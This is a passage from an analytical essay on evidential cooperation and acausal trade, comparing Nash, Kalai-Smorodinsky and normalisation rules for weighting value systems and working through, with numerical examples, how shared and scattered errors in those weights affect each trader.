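There are endlessly many possible agents, with arbitrarily odd goals. A trader can't model them all, and she may have no good evidence about how common any particular one is. On this view, she should return to her own values, the only ones she is certain exist.

Oesterheld replies that she doesn't know how common her own values are either. On a planet where everyone had the same values, she might be justified in giving little weight to any other specific value system. But people on Earth disagree about a great deal, so her values probably have rivals that are about as common, and her ignorance about those rivals is no reason to think they are rare.

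A trader also doesn't need to know others' values in detail. If she is very unsure what a value system recommends, it will have little influence on her choices even at a high weight. She only has to benefit many traders, whoever they are, whereas someone who builds an AI for humanity has to get human values right. If values fill a compact region, a guess that misses one group will probably help a neighbouring one, but if they form small clusters with empty space between them, a near miss may help nobody. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that has almost all human values except boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience for ever. Oesterheld thinks that this would still be much better than a world full of suffering. He also expects that other planets fill many of the gaps between Earth's moral traditions, since different histories would have combined the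 same ideas differently. That is plausible if the universe is large and varied enough, but nobody has observed how values are distributed across it.

Leaving out obscure value systems may also be less of a loss than it appears. Gloor observes that each added value system brings in more agents who might help the trader, but leaves each of them with a smaller share of attention to give her. Finding one's comparative advantage takes longer among three hundred value systems than among three.

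The reply works well for actions that most value systems favour, such as making future agents more cooperative, because a trader can choose those with only a rough idea of who exists. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* analyses such choices with an abstract model of N civilisations, each with its own values. His best guess is that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI treats alien civilisations, and even a factor of 1.5 could change someone's priorities.

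The reply is much weaker when the trader has to set weights. Suppose ten value systems have 5% of the traders each, and 500 others have 0.1% each. A map that shows only the ten omits half of the traders, even though it looks reasonable. Traders who expect every map to omit them have no reason to take part. If they drop out, the map becomes accurate, but the compromise loses what they would have contributed.

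## How are the weights chosen, and what if traders choose by different rules?

Even if every trader knew exactly who takes part, what they want and what they can do, they still couldn't write down a compromise objective, because utility functions have no common scale. If Alice and Bob add their utilities as they stand, Bob's weight $L$ is 1, and he does worse than he would alone. If they double Bob's utilities first, $L$ is 2 in the original units, and both gain. If they multiply his utilities by ten, both traders spend everything on Bob, and Alice gets nothing.

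Oesterheld points out that choosing a scale for a utility function is the same as choosing its weight. A trader who decides to count everyone equally therefore still has to decide what "equally" means, and the other traders have to reach the same decision separately. Some rules fix the scales first and accept the resulting outcome, while others pick an outcome directly and derive the weights from it.

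### Normalisation

A normalisation method rescales each utility function so that some statistic is the same for everyone, then adds up the results. Range normalisation, for example, gives everyone's best option a utility of 1 and worst option a utility of 0. Oesterheld describes two equally powerful agents for whom this works badly. One cares almost exclusively about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, while the other only distinguishes good states from bad ones. Most decisions greatly affect the second agent's expected utility and barely affect the first's, so the compromise nearly always serves the second agent.

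MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for variance normalisation, which takes account of all the options and not just the two extremes. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a set of options, so the compromise objective is $\sum_i u_i/\sigma_i$. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and they want theories that she finds equally credible to have an "equal say" in her decisions. They make this idea precise in two ways:

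- A theory that is indifferent between all options has no say. If we treat a theory's values for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space, its distance from the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation.
- Suppose that the person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory. Her decisions should then improve, by that theory's standards. Only variance normalisation makes the expected improvement the same for every theory.

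Both arguments depend on details that traders could reasonably fill in differently. Other measures of distance lead to range normalisation, or to scaling by the average distance from the median option. If we count only how often the extra confidence changes a decision, and ignore how much is at stake, the second argument supports equalising the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

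Variance normalisation also requires a probability distribution over the options. If Alice and Bob treat every division of their resources as equally likely, the standard deviation is about 3.23 for Alice's utility and about 1.29 for Bob's, so $L=3.23/1.29=2.5$. If they instead treat every feasible value of $y$, the utility that a trader produces for Bob, as equally likely, $L$ is about 2.11. Alice gets 8.75 in the first case, which is less than the 10 she has without trade, and 10.56 in the second.

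MacAskill and colleagues would take the variance over all the decisions that someone might face, because using a separate scale for each decision can lead her to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They weight the options by her prior probabilities, which she holds before seeing any evidence. Traders would need to have the same prior probabilities and know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is hard to use in practice, since they propose a standard for correct decisions, not a method for making them.

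Variance normalisation does have one advantage for traders who work alone. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes individual normalisations, which scale each utility function independently of the others, from collective ones. Variance normalisation is individual once the set of options is fixed, so a trader who has overlooked a value system can still scale all the others correctly, whereas under a collective rule one omission can change every weight.

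### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains from trade. With payoffs $x_i$ and disagreement payoffs $d_i$, it maximises

$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\cdots(x_n-d_n)$$

among the outcomes that leave nobody below her disagreement payoff. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same outcome still comes first.

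In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derives the rule for two parties from four requirements. The solution must not depend on the units of utility. No other feasible outcome may be better for both parties. If their positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. Finally, the solution must stay the same if other options are removed, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

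To prove this, we can set both disagreement payoffs to 0 and choose units so that the outcome with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the payoffs add up to 2. If everything in the square were feasible, (1, 1) would be the solution by symmetry and efficiency. Removing the points that aren't feasible doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

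Traders can act on the solution separately by converting it into weights. A small increase in party $i$'s gain $g_i$ raises the product by a proportion of $1/g_i$ per unit, so the solution maximises the weighted sum in which each party's weight is $1/g_i$. Alice gains about 1.31 and Bob about 0.68, so Bob's weight is $L=1.31/0.68\approx1.92$ times Alice's.

Treutlein considers the Nash solution a plausible focal point because it is simple and several lines of reasoning lead to it. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gets the same rule after replacing the efficiency requirement with the requirement that everyone ends up with strictly more than her disagreement payoff. With more than two parties, a stability condition can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some parties' payoffs stay fixed and the rest renegotiate, they should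 arrive at the payoffs they already had. The Nash solution also predicts the outcome when two people take turns making offers, with a very small risk at each step that the talks break down. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, but admits that this may partly be because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

The choice of disagreement point is open to dispute. Some theorists use the payoffs that would follow if the parties carried out threats, instead of the payoffs without trade. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) lists several other candidates.

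### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, show that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two parties. Let $U_i$ be party $i$'s ideal payoff, the most that she gets in any feasible outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto optimal outcome at which

$$\frac{x_i-d_i}{U_i-d_i}$$

is the same for everyone. Alice's ideal payoff is 15 and Bob's is about 7.63, so their ideal gains are 5 and 4.47. At an $L$ of about 2.01, each of them gets 19% of their ideal gain.

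Unlike the Nash solution, this solution guarantees that if new options raise one party's ideal payoff and leave the other's unchanged, the first party never ends up with less. Traders who think that someone with better prospects should do better might find this rule more natural than maximizing a product.

Treutlein rejects this notion of fairness and finds the axioms for more than two parties contrived. He also gives an example in which three players, two of whom have the same utility function, divide one unit of utility between the two players' shared values and the third player's values. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits it in half. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared values, as if each player had received one third.

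Even traders who agree on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could apply it differently. In Bob's ideal outcome, Alice gets nothing, which she would never accept. If the traders calculate ideal payoffs only from outcomes that leave neither party worse off than without trade, $L$ falls from 2.01 to 1.92 and almost coincides with the Nash solution.

### The rules compared

Each rule gives Alice and Bob the following payoffs if both traders use it. The ranges and ideal payoffs are calculated over the whole feasible set, and the variance is calculated over random divisions of resources.

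| Rule | $L$ | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Raw sum | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |

Range normalisation does well here, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. Treutlein also discusses a rule due to Armstrong. Like Kalai and Smorodinsky's, it measures gains as fractions of ideal gains, but it maximises their sum instead of making them equal. This gives an $L$ of about 1.12, and Bob gets only 2.24.

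Now suppose Alice and Bob choose different rules. It doesn't matter who uses which, because the payoffs depend on the two values of $y$ in the same way.

| The two rules | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.13 | 3.93 | Both |
| Nash and variance | 10.03 | 4.42 | Both |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky and variance | 9.85 | 4.51 | Only Bob |
| Raw sum and Nash | 12.65 | 2.92 | Only Alice |
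| Raw sum and variance | 11.38 | 3.5 | Both |

If one trader uses Nash and the other uses Kalai-Smorodinsky, both gain, and the mismatch wastes only about 0.002 of Alice's utility. If one uses variance normalisation, Alice barely gains when the other uses Nash and loses when the other uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. The last row combines two rules that would each have left someone worse off if both traders had used it. One favours Alice and the other favours Bob, so both traders gain, although Alice could have had 0.56 more without making Bob worse off.

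Where frontiers have corners, different rules can lead to the same actions. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter nine goods. At the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's weight is 12/5 = 2.4 if Bill's is 1. Range normalisation gives Jack a weight of about 2.1. Variance normalisation gives him about 2.3 if each good is equally likely to go to either of them. Any weight between 2 and 3 leads to the same exchange, so Bill and Jack could each use a different one of these rules and still make it.

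### Must every party gain?

Treutlein's main argument against normalisation is that a party who expects to lose will not take part. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 to raise player 2's payoff by 3, while player 2 can only switch to an action that is worse for both. Their utility functions have equal variances, so if player 1 maximises the normalised sum, she makes the sacrifice and gets nothing in return. But no rule could have made both players gain, because player 2 cannot help player 1. Alice and Bob are a better example, because many outcomes would benefit them both and variance normalisation can still fail to select any of them.

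Oesterheld objects to range normalisation on similar grounds. If a millionaire and a beggar get equal weight, the millionaire spends half her wealth on the beggar's wishes and receives little back. Evidential cooperation adds a difficulty of its own, because a trader who accepts a scale because it favours her gets little evidence that the traders it harms will also accept it.

The best defence is that a trader can lose in one situation and still gain on average. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a machine that makes cake. Both machines will make the same flavour, but the agents don't yet know which. Agent 1 values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If they agree on equal weights in advance, whoever prefers the flavour gets all the cake. If both flavours are equally likely,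 each agent expects a utility of 2.2. If they instead waited to learn the flavour and then chose weights that benefit both, each would expect only 1.8, so requiring that everyone gain in every situation would make both worse off on average. Without cooperation, each would expect 1.5.

Treutlein replies that traders always have some beliefs when they decide whether to take part, and must expect to gain given those beliefs. The defence therefore helps traders who commit before they know their position, but it gives Alice no reason to accept 8.75 if she already knows hers.

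Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash solution to uncertainty between moral theories, and tentatively conclude that it is inferior to at least one version of maximising a weighted sum. This is weaker support for normalisation among traders, who, unlike moral theories, can decline to cooperate.

### Counting types

If traders are uncertain about one another's types, the Nash product must include a factor for each type, so the result could depend on how finely a trader divides the types. Suppose a trader lists Bob twice, once with blue eyes and once with brown, although eye colour is irrelevant. The product then contains Bob's gain squared, and $L$ rises from 1.92 to 2.03. Traders have no shared list of types, so one might treat all utilitarians as a single type while another distinguishes five.

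Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, avoid this problem by raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability $p(t)$. The solution then maximises

$$\prod_t (x_t-d_t)^{p(t)}.$$

If Alice's and Bob's types each have a probability of 0.5, each gain has an exponent of 0.5. Splitting Bob into two equally likely types replaces his factor with two, each with an exponent of 0.25. Both types gain the same amount $g$, and $g^{0.25}\times g^{0.25}=g^{0.5}$, so $L$ stays at 1.92. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note the same property when someone divides her confidence in a moral theory between two identical copies of it.

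Treutlein adds that the weighting seems fair when judged before anyone knows her type, because a more probable type can expect to occupy more of the universe. Harsanyi and Selten derive the formula for two players, and Treutlein extends it to many without proving that their axioms carry over. Traders who use different priors will use different exponents. But if they share the exponents, all types expect to gain, no matter how unequal their probabilities are.

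Traders who favour the Nash solution could still disagree at this point. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) generalises the Nash solution from other axioms, which lead to a different solution.

### Small errors in the inputs

Nash required a bargaining solution to depend continuously on the numbers that describe the situation, and the Nash solution does. This means that whatever limit a trader sets on changes in the payoffs, small enough errors in the feasible set or the disagreement point will keep the change within it. For Alice and Bob, modest errors are small enough. If they overestimate Bob's disagreement payoff by 0.1, $L$ moves only from 1.92 to 1.94. But continuity doesn't tell a trader how small her errors have to be, and in other problems a small error may change the payoffs a lot.

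Moreover, although the payoffs at the solution change continuously, traders may lose this benefit when they convert the solution into weights. In the cake game, the Nash solution gives the three players payoffs of about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92, so all of them gain, and the corresponding weights are 1, 0.5 and 2. At these weights, the weighted total is the same whether a strawberry cake goes to player 2 or player 3, and whether a vanilla cake goes to player 1 or player 3. If all three players mistakenly use 1.9 as player 3's weight, she gets no cake, and if they use 2.1, she gets all of it. The players could avoid these jumps by aiming for the payoffs directly, but each would then have to guess which parcels the others are sending.

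## How much do errors in the estimates cost, and who bears the cost?

Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to use the Nash weight of 1.92 for Bob's utility but miscalculate it. If both arrive at 2.3, Alice ends up with 9.71 and would have done better without trade. If one arrives at 1 and the other at 2.9, Alice gets 10.3 and Bob gets 3.9, so both still gain. Alice is therefore worse off when they make the same error than when their weights differ by a factor of almost three.

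The first case is an example of bias, an error in the average of the traders' estimates. The second is mainly an example of dispersion, the spread of the estimates around that average.

### Bias

Both traders gain from a shared weight $L$ only if it lies between about 1.58 and 2.24, so it can be up to about 18% below the Nash value or 16% above it before one of them loses. These percentages stay the same if both traders have more resources. With ten times as much each, the range would run from 5 to 7.07 around a Nash weight of 6.08.

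When the traders share the same error, they still maximise the same weighted sum, so the outcome is Pareto optimal even when $L$ is so high that Alice loses. Comparing their estimates would not reveal the error, because the estimates would agree.

A shared error moves gains from one party to the other, and even a small error moves a large share. If both traders overestimate the weight by 10%, Alice's payoff falls from 11.31 to 10.53, a loss of 59% of her gain from trade, while Bob's gain rises by 56%. If they overestimate it by 5%, Alice loses 29% of her gain.

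### Dispersion

If the traders use different weights, both gain as long as the two weights add up to more than 3.16 and their squares add up to less than 10. Weights of 1.2 and 2.4 give Alice 11.4 and Bob 3.6. If both traders had used the average, 1.8, Alice would have got 11.76 and Bob would still have got 3.6, so using different weights loses Alice 0.36 without benefiting Bob.

We can calculate this waste for any number of traders. Bob's payoff depends only on the average weight, because a trader with a weight of $L$ produces $L$ units of utility for him. The cost to Alice is $L^2/2$ per trader, and the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The waste per trader is therefore half the variance of the weights. In the example, both weights are 0.6 away from the average, so the variance is 0.36 and each trader wastes 0.18. (The formula assumes that no trader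 runs out of resources.)

Not trading is an extreme case of dispersion. Alice acts on a weight of 0 and Bob on a weight of 3.16, and the waste is 2.5. If both used the average weight of 1.58, Bob would get exactly what he gets alone and Alice would get 12.5.

Now suppose there are very many such pairs, and the traders make independent errors that average out to zero. Because utilities are additively separable, only the average over all pairs matters to each type. Bob's type does as well as it would without errors. Alice's type gains 1.31 minus the variance of the weights, so it still benefits if their standard deviation is below 1.14, or about 60% of the correct weight. The standard deviation would reach that limit if, for example, each trader were equally likely to use a weight of 0.78 or 3.07.

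A single pair could not rely on this. In a quarter of pairs both traders would use 3.07, leaving the local Alice with about 5.6, and in another quarter both would use 0.78, leaving the local Bob with about 1.56. This luck averages out in a large population, but the loss per trader stays the same regardless of the population's size. Alice bears all of this loss here because the average weight stays at 1.92. A lower average would shift some of it to Bob.

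Errors that look unbiased can also shift the average. People often misjudge an unfamiliar quantity by some factor, and might be as likely to overestimate it by a factor of 1.5 as to underestimate it by the same factor. Half the traders would then use 2.88 and half 1.28. Their average is 2.08, which is 8% too high, so Bob's type gets 4.16. Alice's type gets 10.03 and loses almost all its gain from trade.

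### The same total loss, with different losers

We can compare bias with dispersion by measuring how each changes the compromise objective. With the Nash weights, the objective is Alice's payoff plus 1.92 times Bob's.

| Weights used | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 18.69 |
| Both use 2.42 | 9.14 | 4.84 | 18.44 |
| Both use 1.42 | 12.98 | 2.84 | 18.44 |
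| One uses 1.42, the other 2.42 | 11.06 | 3.84 | 18.44 |

All three mistakes reduce the weighted sum by 0.25. In general, the loss for a pair is the variance plus the square of the shared error.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, derive a formula of the same form for a large economy in which people act on noisy information. One term covers the errors that everyone shares and another covers the scatter of individual actions around the average, and both grow with the square of the error. If no one's payoff depends on what others do, only the total amount of noise matters, not how much of it is shared.

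But the people in their model are identical until they receive their information, so no group can expect to lose from a shared error. Alice and Bob differ from the start, so if everyone's weight is too high, every Alice loses and every Bob gains. The weighted sum therefore doesn't reliably show whether both types still have a reason to take part.

The result that shared and scattered errors reduce the sum equally also depends on additive separability. If Bob's type had diminishing returns on the total that all traders produced for it, Angeletos and Pavan's analysis implies that shared errors would reduce the sum by more, because scattered errors largely cancel out in the total. In his series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong notes a related effect of uncertainty about how many agents exist. Someone who values the total number of green objects is as happy with a 10% chance that ten agents make them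 as with one agent who certainly will, but someone with diminishing returns prefers the one certain agent.

### Why small disagreements are cheap

If each trader's error has a standard deviation of 10% of the weight, Alice loses less than 3% of her gain to waste. This waste is second order in the error, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter. Halving a shared error only roughly halves the transfer it causes between the parties, because that transfer is first order.

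A trader who maximises a weighted sum chooses an action at which small changes hardly affect the sum. Such a change is a slight gain by one party's standards and a slight loss by another's, and at the agreed weights the gain and loss nearly cancel. They don't cancel for the individual parties, since one ends up better off and the other worse off.

This holds for any smooth, curved frontier, but the curvature determines what counts as small. Let $c$ be the amount by which a trader's rate of exchange rises with each further unit that she produces for Bob. In the example $c=1$. If her weight is off by a small amount $\delta$, then

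- she produces $\delta/c$ too much or too little for Bob;
- this wastes about $\delta^2/(2c)$.

When $c$ is large, errors in the weights barely matter, but Treutlein observes that there may then be little to gain from trade. When $c$ is small, the frontier is almost straight, so even a small error in the weights has a large effect on what she does.

Economists have found that in markets, too, mistakes that cost the people making them little can have large consequences. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* considers firms that hire and produce more whenever demand rises. In a fully classical economy this is a mistake, since only prices should change, but each firm's loss is second order in the size of the shock. Yet if some firms make this mistake, changes in demand can cause fluctuations in the whole economy's output.

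### Thresholds

With straight frontiers, a trader's action stays the same until her weight crosses a threshold, and then it changes completely. Suppose two traders can each keep 1 or give the other 3. Each gets 1 if neither gives, and 3 if both give. Let $W$ be the weight on trader 2's utility when the weight on trader 1's is 1. Trader 1 gives if $3W > 1$, and trader 2 gives if $W < 3$.

| Weights used | Trader 1 gets | Trader 2 gets |
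|---|---|---|
| Both between ⅓ and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both above 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Trader 1 below ⅓, trader 2 above 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trader 1 above 3, trader 2 below ⅓ | 3 | 3 |

If the correct weight is 1, the traders can be wrong by a factor of 2.9 in either direction, together or separately, and lose nothing. If both use a weight of 3.1, trader 1 gives away everything and gets nothing back. All the gains disappear if each trader greatly undervalues the other, but if each greatly overvalues the other, they still do exactly what they should.

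The threshold is far from the correct weight here because so much is at stake. If the gift had been worth only 1.05, a 6% error could have stopped a trader from giving, but the loss would have been only 0.05. More generally, if a trader's estimate of the weighted sum is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every option, she loses at most $2\varepsilon$, because at worst she overestimates the option she chooses by $\varepsilon$ and underestimates the best one by $\varepsilon$. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), which studies people who delegate their choices, likewise bounds the loss by the gap between the delegate's objective and the true one, and its bound doesn't require smooth or concave functions.

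The bound limits how much the weighted sum can fall, but not how much any one party can lose. In the cake game, a tiny change in player 3's weight can decide who gets all the vanilla cake.

Oesterheld uses small stakes to argue that traders shouldn't favour their own values even slightly. Suppose two traders each choose between keeping $x$ and giving the other $x+\varepsilon$. If they favour themselves at all, both will keep $x$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and so miss a gain. This is correct, but each misses only $\varepsilon$. Now suppose a trader gives others' utility a weight of 0.8 when it should be 1, and has many opportunities to give up 1 unit of utility to benefit someone else. She wrongly rejects those that would produce between 1 and 1.25 units. If the benefits are evenly spread over that range, the average loss is 0.125 per rejected opportunity. With a weight of 0.9, she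 rejects fewer opportunities and the average loss is smaller, so the total loss is only about a fifth as large. A long series of all-or-nothing choices therefore behaves much like a smooth frontier.

Without additive separability, a single error can do much more damage. In *Platonia five*, a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people each decide whether to reply to a letter. If exactly five reply, each of the five gets a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If each person replies with probability 1/4, they succeed about 20% of the time. If the letters are numbered and everyone expects numbers 1 to 5 to reply, they always succeed, provided nobody makes a mistake. But if each person has a 5% chance of doing the wrong thing, the success rate falls to about 44%. Oesterheld warns that a perfect plan can be catastrophic when some participants fail to follow it, and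 that traders with different knowledge are especially unlikely to arrive at the same plan.

### Errors about what others want

So far the traders have known what Bob likes and been wrong only about how much weight to give it. They can also give his values the right weight but be wrong about what he likes, and so produce something he doesn't much care for.

Suppose that a trader wants to help someone and has many options. Let $V$ be an option's true value to that person and $X$ the trader's estimate of it. In the simplest model, $V$ and $X$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Then

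$$E[V\mid X]=\mu_V+r\,\sigma_V\,\frac{X-\mu_X}{\sigma_X},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for means and standard deviations. An option that looks two standard deviations better than average is really $2r$ standard deviations better, on average. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore achieves a fraction $r$ of the gain that perfect knowledge would allow, compared with choosing at random.

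With ten independent options, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A trader whose estimates correlate 0.5 with the truth gets half of that, 0.77, which is slightly worse than the 0.85 from choosing among only three options with perfect knowledge.

This rule comes from research on selection tests, and Brogden's *A new coefficient* (1949) gives more general conditions for it. The estimates and the true values must have distributions of a similar shape, and the average true value must rise linearly with the estimate. The rule can fail badly when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the highest estimate is then likely to be one of the noisiest. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) constructs a case in which someone who always takes the option with the highest observed value earns at most a small multiple of what an average option is worth.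 A trader runs a similar risk if she compares familiar values with very obscure ones and takes her guesses about the obscure ones at face value.

Even with equal noise, a trader has to allow for it when she decides whether to help. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that, when the share of options selected is fixed, a lower correlation reduces the average value of the selected options. A trader who helps whenever the benefit appears to exceed her cost doesn't keep that share fixed, so noise also changes how often she helps.

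For example, suppose that the true benefits of a trader's opportunities to help have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that she loses 1 each time she helps. About 16% of the opportunities are worth taking. If her estimates equal the truth plus independent noise, with a correlation of 0.5 between estimate and truth, then 31% look worth taking. If she took all of those, she would lose 1 each time and produce an average benefit of only 0.57. In this model the expected benefit is a quarter of the estimate, so she should help only when the estimate exceeds 4. About 2% of opportunities meet that threshold, and their average benefit is 1.19. She then misses most of the worthwhile opportunities, but her help no longer makes the compromise worse on average.

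### When is helping still worthwhile?

Oesterheld gives a simple condition for when helping others pays. Each of $n$ traders can either produce a benefit $b_u$ for her own values or a benefit $b_{\text{other}}$ for each of $k$ randomly chosen traders. Their decisions are perfectly correlated, they all face the same choice, and helping one value system neither helps nor harms the others. If everyone helps, each trader has a $k/n$ chance of benefiting from each of the $n$ decisions, and so expects $k\,b_{\text{other}}$ in total. Helping is better if

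$$k\,b_{\text{other}}>b_u.$$

Nothing in this condition gives a trader's own values priority.

Now suppose that the traders understand their own values perfectly but estimate others' values with a correlation of $r$. If $b_{\text{other}}$ is the gain that perfect knowledge would allow, the condition becomes

$$r\,k\,b_{\text{other}}>b_u.$$

If a trader can either keep 1 or give 3 to one other trader, $r$ has to exceed 1/3. If the same action could give ten traders 3 each, $r$ would have to exceed only 1/30. Actions that help ten different value systems that much are presumably rare, though, and if the 3 had to be divided among the ten, the threshold would be 1/3 again. Imperfect correlation between decisions raises the threshold. If one trader's decision to help makes another 60 percentage points more likely to help, $r$ has to exceed 5/9 in the one-to-one case.

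A trader's own gains depend on the $r$ with which the *others* estimate *her* values. Her skill at estimating theirs determines what they receive, and benefits her only to the extent that it is evidence that they are equally skilled. If others estimate one party's values with a correlation of 0.8 and another's with a correlation of 0.2, and each party gives up 1 in the one-to-one case, the first receives 2.4 and the second 0.6. The average is 1.5, so the compromise looks worthwhile overall, but the second party has a net loss of 0.4.

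Misunderstanding therefore mainly hurts those whose values are hard to guess or act on. Armstrong expects goals that are simple, or whose existence is easy to deduce, to do best in acausal trade. He also describes a goal that is easy to state but impossible for distant traders to promote. For example, an agent might want as many nodes as possible in a network where every node knows every other node's name. A distant trader can build a second network, but its nodes wouldn't know the names in the first one.

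### Mistaken signs

A trader may get the direction of someone's preferences wrong. Suppose an action either benefits its recipient by $b$ or harms him by $b$, and the trader mistakes one for the other with probability $q$. The expected benefit is $(1-2q)\,b$. If she has to give up 1 to produce a benefit of 3, helping is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 1/3. If her mistakes produced something useless instead of harmful, the expected benefit would be $(1-q)\,b$, and helping would be worthwhile as long as $q$ was below 2/3.

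Whether a mistake can do harm depends on the recipient's values. Armstrong says that a utility function has a negative side if agents with no causal connection to its holder can reduce its value. Someone who wants less suffering can be harmed this way, but someone who only counts good things, starting from zero, can't. A trader can make such a mistake without believing that others like suffering. Armstrong points out that two agents may both value flourishing but define it so differently that a state one values contains what the other regards as suffering. A trader who promotes her own version on the other's behalf may then do harm.

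A trader who knows she may have the sign wrong can limit the damage by leaving that value system alone. Its holders lose her help, but she doesn't harm them. Confident mistakes are more dangerous, particularly if all traders make the same one. If each trader independently has a probability $q$ of 10% of getting the sign wrong, a large population reliably produces 80% of the intended benefit. If instead there is a 10% chance that all traders make the same mistake, the expected benefit is the same, but one time in ten the whole population works against the people it means to help.

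### Omitted value systems

A trader who doesn't know that a value system exists gives it a weight of zero. *Post-AGI Economies* treats leaving something out as a different kind of failure from pursuing a slightly wrong objective, and the example of Alice and Bob suggests why.

A third trader, Carol, has 5 units of resources and the same kind of utility function as Bob, but different goals. If all three traders know about one another, the Nash solution gives Bob and Carol a weight of 1.58 each. Everyone gains if the common weight for Bob and Carol lies between 1.05 and 1.83, so there is more room for shared errors that set it too low than for ones that set it too high. But if Alice and Bob have never thought of values like Carol's, they use the two-party weight of 1.92 for Bob and produce nothing for Carol.

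| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Everyone includes Carol | 12.5 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Alice and Bob omit Carol, who still cooperates | 13.81 | 5.42 | 1.58 |
| Alice and Bob omit Carol, who works only for herself | 11.31 | 3.84 | 3.16 |

If Carol cooperates anyway, she gets half of what she would have had alone, while Alice and Bob do better than if they had included her. Leaving her out is also wasteful. Carol's 1.58 leaves Alice with 1.25 less, because Carol has to produce all of it herself. If the three traders had each produced a third, Alice would have lost only 0.42, since each trader's first units take the least from Alice.

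Alice and Bob may lose their advantage. If Carol expects to be left out and drops out, they end up with the two-party outcome, which is worse for both than including her. Oesterheld adds that a trader who deliberately ignores some value systems has evidence that others will exclude her in some way too. An honest oversight is weaker evidence of this, but it harms Carol just as much.

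## What happens when traders hold different beliefs about who exists?

Alice and Bob left Carol out because they had overlooked her. Even when nobody has overlooked anything, traders can disagree about who exists because they have learned different things. For example, each trader learns her own values, and in Treutlein's model this is the only reason traders' beliefs differ.

### One prior, different evidence

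The traders in the model are $n$ civilisations in separate universes, and chance assigns each of them a type. They start from a common prior, a single probability distribution over the possible assignments. Each then learns only its own type. It can't tell the other universes apart, so it has the same beliefs about each of them.

Suppose there are two types of civilisation, one that values art and one that values knowledge. With probability 1/2, all civilisations have the same type, which is equally likely to be either. Otherwise, a separate coin toss decides each civilisation's type. A trader who values art still gives each case a probability of 1/2, since she was equally likely to value art in both. She therefore gives any other trader a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 of valuing art. By the same reasoning, a trader who values knowledge gives any other trader a probability of 0.75 of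 valuing knowledge, so the two hold different beliefs even though neither has made a mistake.

Let $p(t'\mid t)$ be the probability that a trader of type $t$ gives to another trader's having type $t'$, and let $u_{t',t}(a_{t'})$ be what a trader of type $t'$ contributes to type $t$. If traders of the same type act alike, type $t$ expects

$$EU_t=u_{t,t}(a_t)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(a_{t'}).$$

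The first term is what she does for herself, and the rest comes from everyone else, including others of her own type.

In one of Treutlein's examples, each trader can either compromise, producing 2 for each of the two types, or be selfish, producing 3 for her own type and nothing for the other. Both types are equally likely. With one other trader, she gets 2 + 2 = 4 if both compromise and expects 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if both are selfish. With ten others, she gets 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 if everyone compromises and expects 3 + 10 × ½ × 3 = 18 if everyone is selfish. Selfishness does better with one other trader because she is certain that her own output benefits her type, but her output is a smaller share of the total when there are more traders, and in a vast universe we can ignore it.

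A type then gains from moving from selfish actions $a$ to compromise actions $b$ if

$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\,\big[u_{t',t}(b_{t'})-u_{t',t}(a_{t'})\big]>p(t\mid t)\,\big[u_{t,t}(a_t)-u_{t,t}(b_t)\big].$$

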